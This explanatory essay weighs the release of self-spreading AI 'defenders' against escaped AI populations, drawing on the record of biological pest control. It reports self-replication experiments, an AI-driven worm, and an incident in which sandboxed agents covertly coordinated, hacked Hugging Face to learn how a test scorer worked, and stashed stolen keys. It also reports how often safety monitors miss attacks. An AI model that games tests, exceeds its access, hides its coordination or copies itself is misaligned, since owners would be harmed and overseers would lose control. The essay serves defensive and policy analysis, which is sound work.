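# Releasing AI defenders against escaped AI populations, and the risk that they become invaders

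## Escaped AI populations and biological control

An escaped AI population is a group of copies of an AI system that keep themselves running and copying on computers that no responsible person controls. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed one. If one appeared, its copies would be on machines belonging to many owners in many countries, and switching off one copy would leave the others running. One proposed response is to release defenders, which are other AI systems that find the copies and hinder or remove them. Some proposed defenders would themselves spread from machine to machine. These include hunter/killer AI, which would remove a rogue AI from the machines it occupies, and digital vermin, self-copying programs that would use up the computing power a rogue AI needs.

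Ecologists have done something similar for well over a century. In biological control, they release a living enemy of a pest, such as an insect that eats it or a fungus that infects it. Some releases ended a pest problem cheaply and permanently, but others harmed species that nobody meant to attack. This record is relevant to the AI proposals because insects and self-copying programs, unlike chemical sprays and software patches, can multiply and move after release.

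### What counts as an escape

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, in ways they did not intend. This definition does not require the system to have a motive. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who considered terms like "rogue" risky and said that agents in an incident at the AI company Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." That is a reasonable warning against attributing motives to software.

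News reports use "escape" for very different events. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, may break into a computer it has no permission to use, or break out of a sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which a developer tests it. After either event the model may still be running on hardware that its developer controls, and then the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. A defender has a population to hunt only after a full escape, which requires copies of the model to run on outside hardware, obtain new computing power when they lose the old, and multiply at least as fast as people remove them.

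In the summer of 2026, Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge. Some created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, according to Fortune. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped containment during a test, or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. So misbehavior and breakouts are no longer rare, but an agent can do plenty of harm, including everything on METR's list, without ever running on a machine of its own.

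### Copying weights and copying text files

An escaping AI system might copy its weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without needing permission. But the files are large, and some companies guard them.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by eggsyntax, describes how an AI agent could copy itself without copying a model's weights. Its example is an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. The framework is free to download, and the model that does the reasoning can be one that a company provides over the internet, so the agent only has to copy the few text files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. These total around 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights might take up a terabyte, about twenty million times as much. In the essay's example, a user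 tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud hosting service. The agent uses her login to create a server, installs the framework, copies its text files across and starts a second instance. She asked for this copy, but it becomes a problem if she stops monitoring it or if it moves to a host that no one supervises.

An agent of this kind needs a host, a model provider and usually some money, and eggsyntax describes how each could be cut off. Hosting companies can close the server, model providers can refuse the agent's requests, and payment firms can block its funds. But each of these measures can fail. The agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and it can move to new cryptocurrency tokens, perhaps faster than anyone can shut the old ones down. For these reasons, eggsyntax estimates that shutdown could be anywhere from simple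 to very difficult.

Eggsyntax expects text-file copying to arrive sooner than weight copying and to do less damage, roughly on the scale of computer viruses. Eggsyntax argues that weight copying would be more dangerous because a model able to do it would have to be so advanced that an AI takeover became a real risk. The claim about how advanced the model must be has held up poorly, since within two months researchers had a fairly small open-weight model copying its own weights from machine to machine.

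The essay's point about evolution holds up better. Copies that are good at spreading become common, and a mutation is just an edit to a text file. These agents can also merge and split, which living species mostly cannot. Instructions can also spread without an agent's files. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving notes in shared storage. Green argues that replacing the shared storage with email or chat would provide the ingredients of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

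### Laboratory evidence

The clearest evidence on weight copying comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group Palisade. The researchers gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, together with the software that lets the model act. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The researchers made the targets easy by giving each server one simple flaw and no layers of defense. They tested open-weight Qwen models and closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

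| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that ended in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
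| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often, including Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused 77 times out of 124. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures skill at breaking in and installing a model. It is weak evidence about whether Opus itself could escape, since its weights never moved. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is more informative than the 81% alone. The newest model in the table dates from March 2026.

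The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four servers on three continents, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and did not intervene again. The other three each had a different flaw, and the model reached them in turn in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working. In a more controlled version with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first hop, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

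A population can grow even at these low success rates. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Each copy then leaves *np* successors on average, and the population grows whenever *np* is greater than 1. That takes four attempts per copy if *p* is one in three, and seventeen if *p* is 6%. Real servers are mostly harder to enter than these were, so *p* would be lower, but attempts from a stolen machine cost almost nothing, so a copy could make many of them. A defender can stop the growth without catching every copy if it removes copies early enough, or makes attempts fail often enough, to keep *np* below 1.

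In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led from the University of Toronto tested how far an AI-driven worm could spread inside one organization's network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor and released it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines. The network mixed Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, and the researchers had given each one a common, real-world weakness. Over 15 seven-day runs with no human steering, the worm on average gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

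Older worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, so people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. This worm worked out an attack for each machine it met. By reading published advisories, it exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. When it captured a machine with a graphics processor, it installed another copy of the model there to do the reasoning for weaker machines nearby. Defenders had no central server to seize, and no AI company could cut off service.

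Both experiments measure what a system can do when people tell it to spread, not whether it would try without being told, which Air and colleagues call propensity. The evidence they cite on propensity is more limited. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure when given access to a computing cluster. The Toronto network's builders had also put weaknesses in it, which made it easier for the worm to spread. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a real one would probably have.

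### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented breakout so far happened in July 2026, and no one had told the agents to break out. OpenAI was testing several models in sandboxes, with some safeguards turned off, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that a shared service for installing software could carry messages between sandboxes, and they used it as a message board.

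Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack was unnecessary because the agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they believed those answers also faced a further check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

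Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the next day the company connected it to the intrusion.

In this incident, hundreds of agents coordinated without human direction to break out of a test environment and into another company's systems. It was not a self-sustaining escape, because the agents left only a small script running on Hugging Face's servers to fetch their commands, and OpenAI could still stop the models behind them. METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on July 12. OpenAI then shut down the whole family of models and locked away the weights.

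OpenAI's cleanup was incomplete and did not last, which matters for anyone planning to clear out a population that really had escaped. The company had full authority over its own machines, yet on July 29 it found one more version of the model running, six days after it had reported the family shut down. It had rebuilt the message service after an earlier outage, which erased the board, but by July 8 the agents had made a new one. Removing the running agents also left behind stolen keys that they had put in storage. On July 19, agents running on a different model came across the keys and used them to regain administrator access.

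### The search for escaped populations

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then searched for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the material lacks independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had also searched the web for exposed API keys, which let software use an online account, and had reused them. This is one way for a program to get resources its owner never gave it. However, a wiki post doesn't show where the agent that wrote it was running.

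A case from October is closer in one respect, because it involves an agent designed to run on other people's models without paying. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the agent's full instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including reinfecting machines that someone had cleaned. The decoy did not run the tools, so the capture shows the agent's design but not how well it works. In June, another security company, Sysdig, had observed an attacker running a hacking tool on exposed AI models. Criminals built both tools, which do what the criminals want, so neither is a rogue AI. But both cases show that attackers can find free model access, which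 an agent made of text files would need.

None of this shows that an escaped population exists. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, wrote in mid-October that fully independent replication "remains unproven". That still seems right for the open internet, but it is too cautious for the laboratory, given the chain of copies in Palisade's experiment. The lack of a sighting is only moderately reassuring, because a text-file agent that did nothing conspicuous would look like any other web application that calls a language model, as *Personality Self-Replicators* points out. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has said it "isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026).

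### Biological control

Every plant and insect has natural enemies where it evolved, including predators, parasites and diseases. When a ship or a seed packet carries a species to another continent, most of those enemies stay behind, and the species may multiply far beyond its numbers at home. Ecologists call this enemy release. It does not explain every invasion, since some invaders thrive because people have disturbed the land or because the local species compete poorly. But it suggests a remedy, which is to find what keeps the pest in check in its native range and introduce it where the pest has spread.

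The model case of biological control comes from California's citrus orchards. In the 1880s the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining them. The US government sent an entomologist, Albert Koebele, to Australia, and he shipped back live vedalia beetles, a kind of ladybird that feeds on the scale. Within about two years of the first releases, the scale was no longer a serious problem. Modern programs take longer and run more checks. Researchers survey the pest's home region, bring candidate natural enemies into quarantine, and offer them species that are related to the pest or valued by people to learn what else they attack. If regulators approve, the researchers release the chosen enemy and monitor the results.

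Koebele's method is now called classical biological control, and its releases are meant to be permanent. The control organism breeds, spreads to places that nobody treats, and rises and falls in number with the pest. It seldom wipes the pest out. Both usually persist at low numbers, and the surviving pests feed the control organism, which keeps the protection going without further expense. When growers in California sprayed the insecticide DDT in the 1940s, they killed the vedalia beetles and the scale came back. Other forms of biological control are temporary, such as the parasitic wasps that greenhouse growers buy and release each season. An escaped AI population, by contrast, has no home region where its enemies already live, so engineers would have to build the enemy and decide how long it should last.

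Past releases of biological control organisms point to three risks that also apply to AI defenders. First, the control organism may attack species that nobody wanted to harm, much as a defender might delete legitimate programs or disable machines it had misidentified. Second, the target may adapt. The pests that survive the control organism are the ones that breed, and an AI population could change through the same kind of selection, or faster if one copy worked out how the defender was finding it and passed that on to others. Third, the defender may stay after its target is gone. No one can recall an insect that has established itself across a continent, and a self-spreading defender that outlasted its target would be another population of programs copying themselves onto machines without the owners' consent.

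## The kinds of defender that have been proposed

Proposed defenders differ in whether they copy themselves to new machines or run only where an owner installs them. They also differ in whether they remove the escaped AI, deprive it of something it needs, or only report it.

| Effect on the target | Runs only where an owner installs it | Copies itself to new machines |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or stops it | Automatic shutdown at an AI company; quarantine in a data center | Hunter/killer AI |
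| Starves it | Blocked logins; chips that need a license to run | Digital vermin |
| Reports it | Monitoring software; hotlines for AI agents | None of the proposals below |

Companies are already building and selling several of the stationary defenders. Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin exist only on paper.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The fullest account of self-spreading defenders comes from RAND, a US policy research organization. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world. He assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government, so his options include setting off nuclear weapons in space and shutting down the internet, as well as releasing AI tools.

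Digital vermin would spread quickly and run useless calculations on every machine they reached, starving the rogue AI of computing power. Vermeer credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, whose original version described an accident in which digital organisms evolving in a simulation "went feral" and jumped into real computers. In Vermeer's version, people would release the vermin deliberately. He compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes, and to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

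In ecological terms, the vermin would compete with the rogue AI rather than prey on it. Vermeer himself likens their release to introducing an invasive pest. The comparison is fair, because even vermin that worked exactly as designed would harm the owners of the machines whose computing power they used up.

He lists three requirements for vermin:

- They need advanced hacking abilities, so that they can get into new systems, stay there and run processes.
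- They must be able to modify themselves well enough to settle in unfamiliar computing environments and compete with the rogue AI.
- Ideally, they have a built-in kill switch, so that people can stop them after the crisis.

Vermeer considers the hacking abilities practical, since a rogue AI that had spread this far would presumably have them already. He is less sure that vermin could compete, because a capable rogue AI might adapt faster and wipe them out. He treats the kill switch as optional because stopping the rogue AI may matter more in a crisis than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. But without a switch, the crisis could leave behind a second self-copying population that was designed to evolve.

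For hunter/killer AI, which would remove the rogue AI instead of starving it, Vermeer again lists three requirements:

- It needs the same hacking abilities as the vermin.
- It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent that also has a lot of computing power.
- It must stay under human control or be effectively aligned with people, meaning that it reliably does what they want.

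He suspects that no hunter could be both that capable and that controllable. But he thinks the hunter might have one advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI might have to scrounge computing power from scattered devices. That extra computing power is hard to use if the hunter has to run on the machines it enters, but would be easier to use if the model stayed in a data center and sent out only small programs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked roughly this way, through a small script on its servers.

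Neither list mentions the ability to tell the rogue AI apart from legitimate software. A hunter that deletes programs needs this ability, especially if the rogue AI is a copy of a model that many people use lawfully. Vermin could work without it only by burdening every machine they reached.

Vermeer calls both defenders "tool AI", which he defines as narrow AI whose ability to act independently has been removed or restricted. This label also seems optimistic, because a program that breaks into unfamiliar systems and outmaneuvers an intelligent opponent does not fit that definition well.

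Part of his argument has more support now than it did in November 2025, when he had to assume that AI systems would be able to break into machines and establish themselves there. The Palisade and Toronto experiments of 2026 showed open-weight models doing so, although on machines that the researchers had made easy to enter. Neither tested whether an AI system could find another one and remove it while it resisted, which a hunter would also have to do.

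### Nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns

Vermeer compares the AI tools with two alternatives, both of which look bad. One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, a wire one centimeter long would pick up 500 volts. But each explosion produces a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. There would also have to be a delay between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

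Even then, the damage is hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength, and large data centers may have comparable protection. The pulses might do more harm to the power grid than to the data centers, and people would need the grid in order to fight whatever survived. The pulses would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind.

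An internet shutdown would aim to stop the rogue AI from copying itself further and from coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easier target. But stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
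- **Physical connections.** Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites, private lines and connections within countries.

All of these would seriously harm a society that depends on the internet, and none would remove the rogue AI from any machine. People would still have to remove it, without using the internet to coordinate.

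Vermeer finds that AI tools "appear relatively more likely to be effective" than these alternatives, but he also calls the AI tools highly speculative and warns that they could become a problem themselves. He concludes that no existing technical tool is a reliable response to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on preventing the situation and on planning with other countries beforehand.

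If prevention failed, he would combine the options. Governments might first release AI tools to hunt the rogue AI, then restrict the internet to contain what remained, and keep the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the tools travel over the same network as the rogue AI, so a shutdown that trapped it would trap them too.

Vermeer's ranking gives only weak support for building a hunter. He ran no experiments and reasoned from the assumptions each option needs, and the AI tools may rank higher because nobody knows their drawbacks yet. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or dividing a network into separate parts, because he wanted options with global reach. Those measures are the most similar to stationary defenders, so the paper gives no reason to think that one self-spreading defender would do better than many stationary ones.

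### Preparing defenders in advance

Vermeer's scenario leaves no time to coordinate once the crisis begins. In a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had already proposed laboratories that would prepare defensive AI in case a rogue AI appeared. His proposal concerns who should build defenders and when, and it would fit either a stationary or a self-spreading design. The practical advantage is that a laboratory can test a defender for years before anyone needs it, while a government that improvises one in an emergency will be testing it on the public.

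In March 2026, participants in an online exchange considered a kind of defender that would be easier to start, aimed at agents that copy themselves as text files. Anyone can start such an agent, so the same should be true of protective ones, and together these might act as a kind of immune system for the internet.

The first difficulty with these proposals is recognizing an escaped agent. A defender usually can't read another agent's files, so it has to judge by behavior, much as immune cells respond to markers on a cell's surface. Hosting companies and model providers are best placed to see this behavior. An agent that is copying itself may rent new servers, create accounts automatically, use throwaway email addresses and send a steady stream of requests to a model with no sign of a person involved. Ordinary automated businesses do many of these things, and so do dishonest ones, such as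 networks of bots that write fake product reviews. An agent could also learn to blend in with them.

The immune system comparison has a deeper weakness. The body recognizes its immune cells, feeds them and mostly leaves them alone, but a defensive agent loose on the internet would get no such treatment, and companies would try to shut it down along with the agents it hunted. Those agents would also have an advantage over it, because they could use all their resources to survive and copy themselves, while it would need some of its own for hunting. The defender might also mutate into something harmful, as immune cells do in leukemia and lymphoma.

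One suggested remedy was to give defenders the privileges they lack. Hosting, model and security companies could agree to recognize defenders by a signed credential that expires, or by the fact that they run on a security agency's own servers. People would then supply the defenders with computing power and money while trying to cut off the escaped agents. But one participant thought, at least at first glance, that letting the defenders copy themselves was a bad idea.

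Credentials for defenders would probably work best where companies cooperate, but defenders are least needed there, because a company that can tell an approved agent from an escaped one can cut off the escaped one itself. Where companies don't cooperate, a credential gives the defender no advantage, and it has to compete with escaped AIs on equal terms.

### Stationary defenders

The defenders that companies built in 2026 mostly watch the companies' own agents. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says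 this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

Monitors of this kind miss many attacks. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested some on 40 simulated attacks designed by its researchers. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only 8 every time. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Everyday misbehavior may be easier to spot than attacks built for a test, but the hard cases matter most here because the agents that monitors miss are the most likely to escape.

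Other products cut an agent off from what it needs. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent uses to access other systems. An operator can stop a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building AI chips that run only with a valid license. Such chips could deny computing power to an escaped AI even if the machine's owner did nothing. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the licensing mechanism into all of them, and chips without it would keep working.

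The most ambitious stationary system is NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, which involves more than 100 other companies. As NVIDIA (2026) describes it, software called OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, and a watchdog called Sentry runs on a separate chip. In NVIDIA's newest systems, that chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox would still have to send its requests through hardware it had not taken over. The platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, according to *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026).

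NVIDIA compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its code. But a browser protects only the computer it runs on, and the platform has the same limit. It would not stop an escaped model running on an old gaming PC that has no watchdog chip.

Speed is the main argument for having AI do this work. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers and rogue agents now act faster than human teams can respond. It also reports that when Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyze a breach, the safety restrictions on US models got in the way, so the company used a Chinese model instead. Anyone building a defender could run into the same problem, because hunting an intruder involves many of the requests that AI companies train their models to refuse. Defenders are also limited by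 the computing power they need and by the attention of security teams, some of which already have more new threats and products than they can deal with.

### Defenders that only report

A defender that only reports what it finds can't delete the wrong program. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) described two new hotlines that AI agents can use to report suspected misbehavior by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also lists a hotline for AIs on his online profile and asks humans not to use it.

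Agents may sometimes see things that no human does. An agent in OpenAI's sandboxes could have warned the company early by passing on a few posts from the improvised message board. But it is unclear whether agents would do so, since hundreds of them joined the attack. An escaped AI could also flood a hotline with false reports, or report the defenders.

A registry would make unknown agents easier to notice. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every AI agent and tying it to a person or organization that is legally responsible for it. Their plan includes a way to revoke an agent's authority, and they argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. An escaped copy would have no one legally responsible for it, so it would stand out whenever it tried to open an account or buy something, and registered agents that dealt with it could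 report it. But a registry works only where somebody checks it, and a copy that stole its computing power and bought nothing might never be checked. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the plan's limits.

### Machines that stationary defenders cannot reach

Nearly all of these systems need somebody to install them or act on their reports, so they fail on machines whose owners are absent, unwilling or unaware. Many servers and connected devices run for years without anyone checking them. Some owners might profit from an escaped agent on their hardware, and some governments would refuse to let a foreign company's software search their networks.

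Unaware owners may be the largest group. Blycha and colleagues believe that AI agents are now used in most organizations without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An organization that doesn't know which agents it is running is unlikely to notice another. Citing an October 2026 study by Anthropic, they also say that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. That would put copies on ordinary computers, away from most of the new defenses.

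How much these gaps matter depends on *np*, the average number of successors that each copy leaves. Suppose that stationary defenders protect a share *c* of the machines that the copies attack and stop every attempt there. Each copy then leaves *np*(1 − *c*) successors, and the population shrinks only if that number is below 1. The defenders must therefore protect a share greater than 1 − 1/*np*, which is just over half of the machines if *np* is 2, more than 90% if it is 10, and more than 98% if it is 50.

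Since each attempt takes few resources, *np* could be high. The calculation also favors the defenders, because it assumes that copies choose their targets at random and that protection never fails. Copies that learned to avoid protected machines would keep multiplying until they ran out of unprotected ones.

The case for releasing a self-spreading defender is that owners wouldn't need to install it. It could enter neglected machines through the same weaknesses that the escaped AI had used. Licensed chips are the only stationary defense that could also protect a machine without its owner installing a defender, but they would take years to replace the hardware already in use.

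Releasing a defender has much less to offer against an agent made of text files that relies on a commercial model provider, because the provider can stop the agent without finding the machine it runs on. The case for release is strongest against a population that carries its own weights and runs on stolen hardware, because no company can cut it off. Even then, the defender has to find a way in. Vermeer points out that vermin could fail if the rogue AI had already secured its machines against them, and a hunter would face the same obstacle. An escaped AI would lock either one out by fixing each machine's security flaws after entering it.

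## Whether a defender can be both controlled and effective

To remove an escaped AI from machines it had secured, a hunter would have to be a skilled hacker, and it would have to change its methods whenever its target did. The most serious objection to hunter/killer AI is that people might be unable to control any program that could do this. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only a program that can enter systems and adapt as well as a rogue AI can remove it.
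2. A program can do that only if it is about as independent as the rogue AI.
3. People cannot reliably control a program with that much independence.
4. An effective hunter is therefore a candidate rogue AI itself.

Vermeer makes the point more tentatively. He requires that a hunter be able to beat the rogue AI and that it stay under human control, but he writes of these requirements that "it is possible that they are mutually exclusive", because a constrained hunter might lose to an opponent with fewer constraints. If the full argument is sound, better engineering cannot produce a hunter that is both useful and safe to release.

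### How well AI systems break into defended networks

The argument assumes that an AI system can get into defended machines by itself. The Palisade and Toronto experiments only partly supported this, because the researchers had put weaknesses in the machines. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers had missed.

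OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, with no human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

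Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

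The missing security team matters most for a hunter, because a rogue AI holding a machine could notice the hunter and fight back. Zero Energy did not measure how the models would do against such an opponent. Its result does show that finding a new route through a well-built network no longer takes a human expert. Some targets are still harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

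### Removal by a machine's owner

The owner of a machine can sometimes remove a skilled intruder without outwitting it, by rebuilding the machine. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents run code, revoked the credentials they had taken and rebuilt the machines they had reached. Its staff struggled to work out what the agents had left behind, because scattered code from the hacking test looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. So they rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies of the software, according to SANS, a security training organization.

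Owners can do this because they have powers an intruder lacks. They can disconnect a machine, switch it off or erase it. They can also give a defender an administrator's login, so it doesn't need to break in. A rogue AI that had repaired every flaw on a rented server would still lose the server if the hosting company wiped it.

Hugging Face's cleanup is only limited evidence, though, because the attack was winding down as the agents' runs ended, and nobody had to remove agents that were trying to stay. An escaped AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart from them after the owners had relaxed their precautions. Owners would also need to know which machines to wipe. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have not established what kind of detection system could find most of a swarm that keeps moving, or how many false alarms it would raise.

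A released defender also has to find the escaped copies, so poor detection is not a reason to release one. Where a machine's owner is absent or refuses to act, plausibly only another capable intruder could remove the rogue AI. With the owner's help, a technician or a much less capable program could do it.

### Computing power and the cost of hunting

When owners won't cooperate, a hunter that can use whole data centers may still have more computing power than the AIs it hunts. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints that keep a hunter under control, if more computing power does make an AI system more capable.

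Judging by the Zero Energy costs, funding would probably help a defender a good deal. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000. An escaped population could not easily match that. It might also have to use a small model, as the Toronto worm did, because a worm can use only the hardware it captures.

But a hunter needs more than computing power. The quality of the model matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a network that its successors always compromised, although the AI Security Institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A hunter's owners could usually choose the best model available, but this would give them no advantage if the escaped AI were a copy of the same model. A hunter with extra computing power would also still need to know where to look, and a foreign company wouldn't answer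 its request for access any sooner.

A self-spreading hunter also has to divide its effort between hunting and copying itself, while a rogue AI need only copy itself. Suppose a copy of either program would leave *g* successors per generation if it only spread. Hunters spend a share *h* of their effort on hunting, so each leaves only *g*(1 − *h*) successors and removes *k* rogue copies per generation. If there are *H* hunters and *R* rogue copies, the next generation has *g*(1 − *h*)*H* hunters and *gR* − *kH* rogue copies. The ratio of hunters to rogue copies therefore rises only if *kH*/*R* is greater than *gh*.

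For example, let *g* be 2, and let hunters spend a fifth of their effort on hunting. If there are as many rogue copies as hunters at the start, each hunter must remove more than 0.4 rogue copies per generation. If there are ten times as many, each hunter must remove more than four. Hunters that fall short at the start fall further behind in every later generation. The calculation favors the hunters, because it assumes that rogue copies are no harder to find when they become rare.

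The vedalia beetles that saved California's citrus orchards did not face this trade-off, because they needed to eat scale insects to breed. A hunter that deletes a rogue copy gains at most the use of the machine the copy ran on. But a hunter that runs in its owner's data center avoids the trade-off too, because the owner supplies its computing power and it does not need to spread. An owner with enough hardware could also launch thousands of hunters at once, which would raise *H*/*R* from the start. The trade-off is therefore a strong objection to self-spreading defenders but a weak one to stationary defenders.

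### Two kinds of independence

A program can be independent by choosing its own methods or by continuing to run when people want it to stop. The argument against hunters does not distinguish between these two kinds of independence, but a program can have the first without the second.

In the Zero Energy runs, the models worked for many hours without instructions and tried things that nobody had suggested. But they had no internet access and ran on hardware that the institute controlled. They were very good at breaking into systems, and this did not require the ability to survive without their operators.

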